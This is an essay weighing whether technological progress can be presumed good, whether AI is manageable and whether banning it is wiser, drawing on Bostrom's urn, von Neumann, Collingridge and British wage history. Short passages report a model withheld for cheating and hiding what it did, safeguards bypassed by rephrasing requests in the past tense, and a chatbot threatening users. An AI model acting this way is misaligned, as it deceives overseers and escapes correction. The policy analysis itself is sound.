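# Can technological progress be assumed good or manageable? The evidence on managing AI and on banning it

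## The three claims and what they mean

Technology policy consists of a society's decisions to encourage, direct, restrict or forbid new technologies. Rich democracies have usually encouraged them. Their governments pay for research and protect scientists' freedom to pursue it. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* spells out the presumption behind both practices, that innovation mostly does good. Artificial intelligence (AI) has put that presumption in dispute. Some people now want governments to forbid parts of AI development, others want rules and inspections, and others think existing law is enough.

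The dispute involves three claims. The first is that technological progress is not automatically beneficial or manageable. The second is that nobody yet understands some parts of how to manage AI. The third, and most contested, is that banning AI outright would be more sensible than trying to manage it.

The claims depend on one another. If progress were reliably good, managing AI would matter little, and so would gaps in knowledge about how to do it. A ban would be hard to justify if management were reliable, because it would give up AI's benefits to avoid harms that milder rules could have prevented. So the case for a ban requires both that AI may do serious harm and that milder rules may fail to prevent it.

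The case for a ban also depends on the ban working better than the management it replaces. A ban needs definitions, inspectors, courts and often agreement between states. If regulators cannot see inside AI companies well enough to manage them, they may also struggle to enforce a ban on what happens there. The best reply is that some bans are easier to check than good behaviour, since a very large data centre is easier to detect than a model's intentions.

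The dispute is mostly about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write, program, analyse images and do many other jobs. The most capable current models are called frontier AI. Developers now run them as agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates agents by how long the tasks they can finish would take a human. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours (range 5 to 66) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the figure at about a working week by November 2026, but reports that the same models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgment. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*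 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Use has grown as well. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### Three meanings of "beneficial"

The weakest meaning is that the gains add up to more than the losses. Few people dispute this about technology as a whole. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson attack optimism about technology in their book *Power and Progress*, but in a passage quoted by MIT Sloan they grant that "we are greatly better off than our ancestors".

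The dispute is about fair distribution. In *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, Acemoglu told Viswanath that techno-optimists, whose view he opposes, believe great advances in technology automatically improve life for society, and especially for workers. But total gains can rise while many people lose. A structural reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that an innovation's benefits tend to be expected, concrete and immediate, and private parties can capture them, whereas its harms tend to arrive late and without warning and to fall on everyone. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims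 bear a cost that does not appear in the developer's accounts. Still, stopping innovation is not the obvious remedy. An essay in Diplomatic Courier argues that unrelenting resistance to change leads to stagnation, and that better institutions can sometimes reduce the destruction change brings.

The most demanding meaning is that progress does not carry even a small chance of ruin. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Nassim Taleb and colleagues, 2014) defines a ruin problem as one with a non-zero probability of unrecoverable loss, such as a gambler losing everything and being unable to keep playing. If the chance of ruin each year is p, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small p is. At 1% a year, the probability of ruin within a century is about 63%. The risk of human extinction,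 or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is usually called existential risk.

The arithmetic assumes that the risk recurs every year at the same size. A danger that people face only once, or learn to reduce, does not build up in this way, so the result depends heavily on whether AI poses a one-time or a continuing risk. A blunter objection is that nobody can put a number on p. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. That objection counts equally against confident forecasts of doom and of safety. A long record of positive totals cannot supply the missing data, because only people who survived could have compiled it.

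### Three parts of "manageable"

*Social Control of Technological Risks* reduces risk management to two requirements. Society needs knowledge of the risks and their causes, and it needs control, which means the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to act. It helps to split control into steering a technology beforehand and correcting mistakes afterwards. A technology is then manageable to the extent that people can foresee its harms, steer it, and correct errors in time.

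Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find similar elements in the research on responsible innovation, the idea that innovators should anticipate effects and change direction in response. They trace much of this research to David Collingridge, who observed that a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects and hard to change afterwards.

Many inventions work before anyone understands why, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr points out in *Is Technology our Enemy?*, published by IEP Bocconi, so their effects are often hard to foresee. The same is true of AI, whose developers cannot always predict what a newly trained model will do.

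Steering AI is difficult for a different reason. Bengio and colleagues explain that training rewards a model for something measurable, such as predicting the next word of a text, while the developer wants, for example, accurate and helpful answers. These goals only partly overlap. Developers add safeguards later, but researchers have bypassed some of them just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

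Societies can correct a technology's harms only if they act in time. They let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they began to clean them up, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts that sequence as a success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime. Some AI releases cannot be corrected at all, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies.

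Weakness in one part need not make a technology unmanageable. The risk of rare disasters in civil aviation is hard to calculate in advance, yet aviation has an excellent safety record because operators build in redundant protections, standardise designs and track small failures closely. Optimists about AI can fairly cite this record. But aviation's protections are built into a limited number of standard machines and competent organisations, whereas the same article lists AI among its "weakly defined technologies", where one name covers many activities with different risks. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) adds that the ability to observe a system, trace its actions to a cause or intervene in it depends on the system's design and cannot be added after deployment.

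### Who manages AI

Management of AI is everything people do to keep it useful and safe short of forbidding it. It happens at three levels.

Developers train, test and monitor their models. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* that in 2026 OpenAI dropped the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it strayed from its instructions too often, tended to cheat and did not always disclose what it was doing.

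Organisations that use AI decide who may use it, what they may use it for, and what happens when it goes wrong. Brazil's courts, for example, must report harmful incidents with generative AI within 72 hours, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

The public acts through law, liability and treaties. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a Utah law that requires chatbots in various applications to identify themselves as synthetic.

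Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence that these measures work in practice, partly because so few rules require anyone to report failures. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, which exclude the United States and China, only EU law requires AI providers to report serious incidents.

### From ordinary law to a permanent ban

Even where a government has passed no AI law, courts apply the general law of negligence, crime and contract to AI, as Bommasani and colleagues illustrate with an early internet case. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that compromised between 5 and 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Ordinary law acts after the harm and one case at a time, so Morris's conviction under a computer-crime statute did not fix the weaknesses his program had exploited.

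Special liability rules go further by making developers or users pay for the harm they cause and leaving them to work out how to avoid it. With AI, it can be hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application, the deployer and the user. Liability also does little to prevent ruinous harm, since no company could pay the damages.

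Licensing requires approval before release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes a strict version, in which frontier models can be released only when the government can assure the public that they are safe and aligned (that they pursue the goals people intend). Licensing would amount to a ban if the government never granted a licence.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. A moratorium, or pause, stops some activity, with a stated end date or review. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the best-known call for one, an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the letter as an early step in a shift in expert and government concern about losing control of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes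 a short pause from a long moratorium and treats the pause as time to set up the monitoring and enforcement that the moratorium would need.

A conditional ban lasts until a named condition is met, such as scientific consensus that the technology is safe, rather than until a set date. It could end in a year or never. A permanent ban has no date or condition for ending.

Governments can choose different points on this scale for different uses of AI. For example, they can leave translation software to ordinary law, license medical AI and ban a few uses altogether. They also have means other than commands. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) sorts the options by whether they use information, legal authority, money or the state's own organisations, and by strength, from voluntary guides and prizes to binding law and state-owned infrastructure.

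### What "ban AI" can mean

A prohibition, or ban, is a rule that forbids a use, a product, a scale of training or a line of research, rather than setting conditions on it. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, including some in guidance or unpassed bills. Ninety target a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. The target affects enforcement, because an inspector can test for a capability before release but a forbidden use comes to light only after someone has engaged in it.

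Even bans aimed at the same danger may have little in common. Rules about loss of control, where an AI system acts outside anyone's power to stop it, take four forms in the same collection:

- Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates rules out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people.
- New South Wales sets limits on self-replication and asks for a kill switch.
- India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions.
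- The EU's code of practice obliges the developer not to proceed.

Proposals to ban AI can target very different things. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey paper, asked separately about banning the development of AI smarter than humans, banning data centres large enough to train it, and banning work on sentient AI. A person could sensibly support any one of these bans and reject the others. The paper then averaged the answers into a single score for "banning advanced AI technologies", which is convenient for statistics but unhelpful for drafting a law.

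Scale is the easiest target to define in law, because the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model can be counted. California's SB 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though it imposes reporting duties, not a ban. A limit on training would still let developers improve results by using more computing power when a model runs.

Bans differ in duration, from the six months proposed in the letter to permanent, and in territory. A national ban leaves developers abroad free to continue, while a worldwide ban needs a treaty and a way to verify compliance. Bans also differ in whether they provide for detecting breaches. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not say who would detect a breach. Absolute prohibitions, which allow no exceptions, tend to have the least enforcement, and 27 of the 39 name no means of detection.

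### What would count as evidence

People who disagree about AI policy often disagree first about what counts as evidence. Medicine relies heavily on randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues consider the science of AI too immature for that standard, and they also accept evidence from history, modelling and simulation. They point out that we can reliably predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode.

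*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, takes the stricter view that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers make major commitments. Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased in one direction. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many of them have taken money or jobs from AI companies. There is also no data on events that have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger, for instance, had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

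These are good reasons not to treat a lack of evidence of harm as a sign of safety, but they do not justify any particular ban. Casper and colleagues do not claim that they do, and ask instead for rules that would make evidence public. The two camps also disagree less than their dispute suggests, since Rishi Bommasani, first author of the 2024 article, was a lead writer of the California report, which has the broader standard.

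Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma": early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting may leave society exposed. Which mistake is worse depends on whether people can recover from the harm. If they can, waiting lets them learn more while the damage stays limited, but if the harm is irreversible, the decisive evidence would arrive too late to use.

The table shows what each kind of evidence can contribute. A natural experiment (fourth row) is an event that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one, so researchers can compare the two.

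| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Whether a conclusion follows, and which premise the dispute turns on | Whether the premises are true |
| History | Who gained and who lost from earlier technologies, and how long repair took | Whether AI will follow the pattern |
| Economic models | How the best policy changes with the size of the risk or benefit | The true size of either |
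| Trials, natural experiments and incidents | What a system or rule did in known conditions; that a given failure is possible | How later models will behave; how common failures are, when many go unreported |
| Counts of research | Where attention and money go | Whether the work is any good |
| Past bans | Whether states can write, enforce and keep a ban | Whether AI is as easy to detect or as cheap to give up |
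| Surveys | What people believe and would support, given the wording | Whether they are right |
| Texts of laws and proposals | What a rule would forbid, and who would enforce it | Whether it would pass, or anyone would obey it |

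## Arguments for and against assuming that progress is good

A presumption is a default that stands until someone gives a good reason to set it aside. People who presume that progress is good can therefore accept that some inventions are bad, but they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a new technology.

### The optimist's case

The first argument for assuming that technological progress is good is that it has been good in the past, which even people who fear technological catastrophe accept. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the cumulative effect of invention so far overwhelmingly positive. Human population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and over the past two centuries income per person, living standards and life expectancy have all risen.

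A good record could be luck, so optimists also need to explain it. The economist Julian Simon did so for natural resources in the American Physical Society's *Resources and Population* (1996). Growing populations and incomes raise prices, which leads people to look for new supplies. Most fail, but a few find new sources or substitutes that leave humanity better off than if the shortage had never happened. Reason's *Does Doom Loom?* (1984) applies the same reasoning to problems in general. It notes that long trends can reverse, as the number of horses in the United States did, and relies on experience only "absent strong theoretical reasons to the contrary".

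Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, extends the argument to safety in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*. He argues that societies need not trade progress against safety, because safety is one of the things that progress produces. For example, electric light at first caused more fires, although it should have reduced them by replacing candles and oil lamps. By the early 1890s investigators had traced the fires to exposed wiring and badly made appliances. Fire insurers then sponsored Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested products, inspected factories and bought samples on the open market to check that manufacturers were not cheating. By 1923 the laboratories were labelling more than half a billion items a year.

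The third part of the case is that delay does harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and calls these deaths "a form of murder". If a treatment would save 50,000 people a year, holding it back for three years means that 150,000 people die whom it would have saved, and nobody will ever know who they were. Calling this murder assumes that faster AI would save more people than it kills, which the other side disputes. But Andreessen is right that delay can lead to deaths, and advocates of caution often leave this out.

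Optimists disagree about how much technology can do alone. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve every material problem. Crawford rejects the idea that every problem has a technological solution, and points out that road safety came from driver licensing and campaigns against drunk driving as well as from seat belts. His book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* also values technology only because it ultimately promotes human well-being. Crawford's version of optimism is stronger because it requires less proof. The physicist Mark Buchanan objects in *Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?* (The Guardian, 2025) that technology always creates new problems. Crawford agrees that it does, but the two disagree about whether people can be relied on to solve the new problems in time.

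### Externalities

The insurers had a strong reason to prevent electrical fires because they paid for the damage. Often the people who could prevent a harm do not pay for it, so no rising price sets off Simon's mechanism. According to the argument from externalities, inventors and their customers weigh only their own gains and losses, so they will adopt some technologies that do more harm than good. Commercial success therefore does not prove that an invention benefits society.

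Crawford's own history of smog illustrates the problem. In 1943 smog made Los Angeles residents weep and cough. In 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a small catalytic converter, which turned combustible exhaust gases into carbon dioxide and water. Converters became standard on new American cars in 1975. Engineers needed some of those 21 years to make a converter that could survive heat, vibration and contaminants for the life of a car. But car companies began intense research only after the clean-air laws of the 1960s required drastic cuts in emissions. By the early 1980s technology had cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by 76% from 1960s levels, and those of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 96%.

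The best reply is that benefits spill over as well. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates. If everyone else gets the other 98%, markets probably produce too little innovation. This is a good answer to a general suspicion of technology. It is a poor defence of any particular invention, because the way people share the benefits does not tell us how large the harms are. (Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson also dispute, on historical grounds, that the gains spread so readily.)

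Another reply is that governments can tax or regulate the harm, as they did with smog. That is much harder when the harm crosses borders. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. A saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people. If people became twice as resistant to temptation, so that tempting half of them took a saving of 2% rather than 1%, this would prevent disaster only where the saving was between 1% and 2%. Bostrom concludes that better values would give only partial protection, so states would have to agree on rules and enforce them.

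### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulation also has to come at the right time. Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that it rarely can, because regulators do not know what to change when a technology is new. Later, they find it hard to change anything because people have built businesses, habits and other technologies around it.

Old forecasts by clever people make the first half of the dilemma easy to believe. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), John von Neumann looked a few decades ahead. As a pioneer of the computer and a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, he was about as well placed to do this as anyone has been. He thought energy might become free and expected people to intervene in the climate on a vast scale, but neither happened. *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), an annotated reprint on the blog Fabius Maximus,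 remarks that scientists are still not close to understanding the atmosphere well enough for such intervention.

Yet early knowledge of a harm does not help much if the technology is already entrenched. Von Neumann also wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He had noticed one of the great harms of the coming century, but this made little difference because industry already ran on coal and oil. As late as 2019, Bostrom wrote that efforts to curb emissions had not achieved much globally.

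Learning how to look for harm takes time too. From 1938, American law required drug companies to test the safety of their products before selling them. According to Crawford, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration then spent two decades working out what a proper test was, including how many animals to use, which species, and how long the test should last. They published their guidelines in 1959.

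Still, people can sometimes correct an entrenched technology without replacing it. In 1969 General Motors exhibited two steam cars as cleaner alternatives to the petrol engine. They travelled less than about 10 miles per gallon and took minutes to warm up, and the company soon retired them. The catalytic converter worked because it left the engine in place. Collingridge similarly advised choosing technologies that will be easy to correct, since forecasts are unreliable.

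The dilemma is therefore a matter of degree, and it bears more on whether people can manage a technology than on whether the technology does good. It is also a problem for early bans, because legislators who ban a new technology know as little about its effects as its promoters do.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom asks what would happen if an invention caused harm that, unlike smog or drug side effects, left nobody alive to deal with it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

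Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing terrible crimes, the world has no reliable system for solving global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Most actors pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

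Nuclear weapons came fairly close to being something individuals could make and use to destroy a city. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, an obstacle nobody planned. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and some would have. Bostrom distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable, and considers how much one actor's caution would help with each.

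| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's illustration | Would one actor's caution help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can build from common materials | Hardly at all |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear strike that protects the attacker from retaliation | Not much |
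| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Hardly at all |
| 0 | The technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Yes, unless less careful actors follow |

Experts have made the kind of mistake that the last type requires. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. The actual explosion was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom comments that we were lucky the mistake was in the second calculation rather than the first.

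Bostrom calls it an open question whether a black ball exists, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. The physicist Michael Nielsen goes further in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He expects that people will one day discover "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, inexpensive instructions that let a small group do catastrophic damage. He notes that people who worry about existential risk tend to share this expectation, while people who dismiss the risk tend not to. He suspects that professional training explains part of the difference, because physicists and chemists have a sense that many economists lack of how much potential in the physical world is still undiscovered.

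That account of the disagreement is candid, but a feeling acquired in a laboratory is a weak argument. Nielsen accepts that outsiders may reasonably ask for more, and explains why they are unlikely to get it about AI. Any route to disaster that people can describe today is, by definition, one that can be found without superhuman intelligence, and people who think they have found one are reluctant to publish it. These are fair explanations for the lack of detailed evidence, but they don't replace it.

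The best reply to the urn argument is that whether a technology is a black ball depends on the society that discovers it. In Nielsen's examples, a germ that would kill one population may do little to another that has immunity, and long-range missiles would threaten a country less if it already had an effective shield. Every protective invention may therefore make some later discoveries less dangerous, and a richer and more capable society has less to fear from the same discovery. This helps less if some technologies defeat every defence, as Nielsen thinks an easily made self-replicating substance might.

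Other critics attack Bostrom's remedy. He says the world would need constant surveillance of everyone to deal with technologies that let anyone kill millions. He sketches a wearable device with cameras and microphones that would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output in total. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that such technologies exist but denies that his recommendation is helpful. That may be right, but a flaw in Bostrom's remedy would not show that technological progress is safe.

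### What a record of survival can show

An optimist may answer that humanity has made a great many inventions and survived so far. How strong this evidence is depends on the size of the risk.

Suppose that since 1945 technology has carried a constant 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through 80 years without one is 0.995⁸⁰, or about 67%. A world with that risk would therefore probably have the same clean record as a world with no risk at all. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the risky world a probability of

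(0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.40.

Eighty years without a catastrophe have moved this person from 50% to 40%, yet a 0.5% annual risk means a 39% chance of catastrophe in the next hundred years. At that risk, it would take about 600 years without a catastrophe before such a record had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The 80 years are stronger evidence against larger risks, since at 5% a year the chance of avoiding catastrophe for that long would be under 2%.

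The evidence may be even weaker for extinction, because only survivors can check the record. Some people conclude that we can learn nothing about the risk of extinction from having survived, in which case the probability in the example stays at 50%. Others disagree, and cite the philosopher John Leslie's story of a prisoner whose firing squad all miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe anything else, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. The disagreement makes little difference here, because the probability is between 40% and 50% either way.

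The point about missing observers does not apply to a catastrophe that kills 15% of humanity, which the survivors would remember, or to near misses. Researchers have found several Cold War incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war, though they dispute how much luck it took to escape. Weak evidence of safety is also not evidence of danger, so someone who had no reason to fear a technology before looking at the record will not find one there.

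A simpler weakness of the record is that it is about other technologies. Decades without nuclear war provide very little evidence about AI agents, and our species' 300,000 years of survival are evidence mainly about natural dangers such as volcanoes and asteroids.

### Von Neumann's case against prohibition

Von Neumann doubted that technology's past record would continue. He argued that for two centuries industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology by expanding into more territory and forming larger political units. By 1955, he thought, the effects of technology were reaching a global scale, leaving no room for further expansion. He still held that technologies are always beneficial, directly or indirectly, but thought that the more useful a technique is, the more it can destabilise the world.

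Von Neumann called forbidding the most dangerous techniques a "pseudosolution", for several reasons. He argued that the parts of science depend on one another so closely that suppressing one permanently would eventually mean stopping them all. Useful and harmful techniques are also too closely related to keep apart for long. Governments had tried to separate secret military science from open science, and their successes lasted perhaps five years. Because military rivals can gain by breaking a ban, enforcement would have to be worldwide, and a world able to create such an authority would already have solved the international problems that made the ban necessary. Finally, he thought a ban on invention was so foreign to industrial civilisation that people would accept one only after the disasters it was supposed to prevent.

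He proposed "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" instead of a ban. He doubted that anyone could plan much further because, according to a passage reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, most first guesses about a technology's social effects turn out to be wrong. This is sensible advice for dangers that arrive gradually, but it is less reassuring if one wrong decision could leave no chance to make another.

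Bostrom agrees with much of this. He writes that stopping all technological development is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he thinks people can sensibly leave particular lines of research alone. His example is using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would make bombs easier to build. The general principle, differential technological development, is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up the ones that protect against them.

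Von Neumann and Bostrom differ most over the value of a few years' delay. Von Neumann says that a separation of useful from harmful techniques would have to last, so a gain of five years is close to worthless. Bostrom thinks five years could decide the outcome. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, because a vaccine that arrives before an engineered virus is worth far more than one that arrives after it. Von Neumann is therefore right about a temporary delay only if nobody develops the protection in the meantime.

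Differential development also requires knowing which technologies are protective, which is difficult because of Collingridge's dilemma. Nielsen gives the example of brain–computer interfaces, which some people hope will help humans keep up with AI. They might help against an AI that has escaped control, but they might also create new opportunities for misuse. He has a similar worry about AI that faithfully does what its user wants, which seems protective but would be dangerous if the user were a doomsday cult. Bostrom admits that the principle is hard to apply and that it offers no lasting solution where attack remains easier than defence. It works best in clear cases, such as avoiding work on biological weapons and improving the detection of disease outbreaks.

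### Which arguments defeat the presumption

Externalities and the Collingridge dilemma only qualify the presumption that progress is good, by making it depend on laws that require those who cause harm to pay for it and on keeping technologies correctable. Both conditions are largely compatible with Crawford's version of optimism but not with Andreessen's.

The urn and the survival argument are stronger objections, but only in combination. An optimist can answer the urn argument alone by pointing to thousands of harmless draws, and the survival argument alone shows only that we are ignorant. Together they defeat the presumption for technologies that could plausibly cause an irreparable disaster, because the urn gives a theoretical reason to expect an exception and the record is too short to rule one out. The 1984 Reason article allowed for such a theoretical reason. The presumption still holds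 for a better battery or a new translation program, and delaying them still means going without their benefits.

None of these arguments can show whether frontier AI is more like the battery or the bomb, which is a factual question. If it is more like the bomb, its developers lose the benefit of the doubt, but supporters of a ban would still have to explain, in answer to von Neumann, how to enforce it.

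## What history shows about who gained and who was harmed

Over the past two centuries people have become far richer and far less likely to die young. World output per person was about fourteen times higher in 2022 than in 1820, after inflation, according to the Maddison Project Database, which economic historians use to compare incomes over long periods. Life expectancy at birth rose from about 29 years in 1800 to about 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before five. By 2023, the United Nations estimates, fewer than four in a hundred did.

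The early figures are rough because few countries kept good records, but no plausible error would reverse the trend. Technology was not the sole cause, since vaccines and clean water saved many lives only after governments paid for clinics and pipes. Averages over two centuries also do not show what happened to the people who lived through the first fifty years.

### The productivity bandwagon

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson use the term "productivity bandwagon" for the belief that higher productivity raises wages by itself. Johnson told Viswanath that the trouble with this belief is the word "eventually". By his reckoning, the wait for higher wages in Britain lasted 120 years, from the 1720s to the 1840s, when children as young as six were still pushing coal carts underground.

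The economic argument in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Average productivity is output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is what one more worker would add to output, and it determines how much an employer will pay to hire someone. Suppose ten people make 100 shirts a day, and then the owner buys a machine that lets two people make 200. Average output rises from 10 shirts per worker to 100. But a third worker might add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer higher pay.

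Wages can still rise with productivity. Automation may make a product so cheap that sales boom and employers need more people for the jobs machines cannot yet do. New technology may also have a stronger effect by creating new tasks, as railways and heavy industry did for designers, repairers and clerks. Even then, workers need enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. In early industrial Britain they had no legal right to bargain collectively, and before 1832 fewer than 10% of men could vote.

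In the book's medieval case, workers had almost no power. Mills and better farming methods raised output, but lords and the Church took much of the surplus. In 1191 a dean named Herbert built a windmill at Bury St Edmunds, and the local abbot, whose own mills stood to lose business, ordered it torn down. Few critics dispute this part. Reason's *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress* objects only that nobody needs to be told feudalism is a poor economic system. Britain after 1780 is a harder test, because its workers were legally free to change jobs.

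### The handloom weavers

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn needed weaving, which people still did by hand at home, so the first wave of machines made weavers prosperous, and many former spinners took up weaving.

According to Acemoglu and Johnson, handloom weavers earned 240 pence a week in 1806, about twice as much as cotton factory workers. By 1820 they earned 99 pence, less than factory workers, and their real wages had more than halved. A parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's earnings would buy. The average of the four fell from 281 pounds of food around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book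 to say that he had changed his mind.

Weavers who petitioned for help had a motive to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same collapse. It is less clear how much of that collapse the power loom caused. In 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, whose wages had been falling since about 1800. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers rose by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 even as their pay fell. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in pay, and machines then destroyed the trade. Acemoglu and Johnson explain that weavers stayed because they had little other work to go to. If so, the harm a machine does to workers depends partly on what other work they can find.

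Wage figures also leave out the control over their work that weavers cared about. At home they had decided when and how hard to work. Factory owners set the hours and agreed among themselves not to hire people who had quit another local employer. Tens of thousands of weavers kept working at home for less than a factory would have paid them.

### The Engels' pause

One trade can collapse while most workers prosper, so the argument depends on national wages. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) gave that name to the decades when British output per worker rose but wages hardly moved, a period Friedrich Engels described in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. In Allen's data, profits' share of national income rose from 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the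 middle of the nineteenth.

Later work has narrowed the gap between output growth and wage growth. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that Allen's method should have given 39% growth for output, and that Allen's own index of living costs gives 18% for wages. Crafts then used newer estimates of national output, which bring the two figures closer still. Most wage series start from daily pay and guess how many days people worked. To avoid that guess, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, looked at workers hired by the year.

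| Estimate for 1780–1840 | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 46% | 12% |
| Crafts, with newer output data | 38% | 21% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | 35% |
| Gregory Clark, as Crafts reports him | – | 46.5% |

The two highest wage estimates are still disputed. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them, and Acemoglu and Johnson also keep using Allen's price index. But even in Crafts's cautious wage series, the gap had almost closed by 1850.

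Crafts also argues that factory owners grew rich mostly at the expense of landowners, not workers. By his measures, wages rose slowly relative to the prices of what workers bought. But they rose about as fast as output per worker when measured against the prices of what Britain produced, because exports such as cotton cloth were becoming cheaper. Labour's share of national income therefore hardly changed, going from 61% in 1770 to 60% in 1860, while capital's share rose from 17% to 31% and the landowners' share fell from 22% to under 9%.

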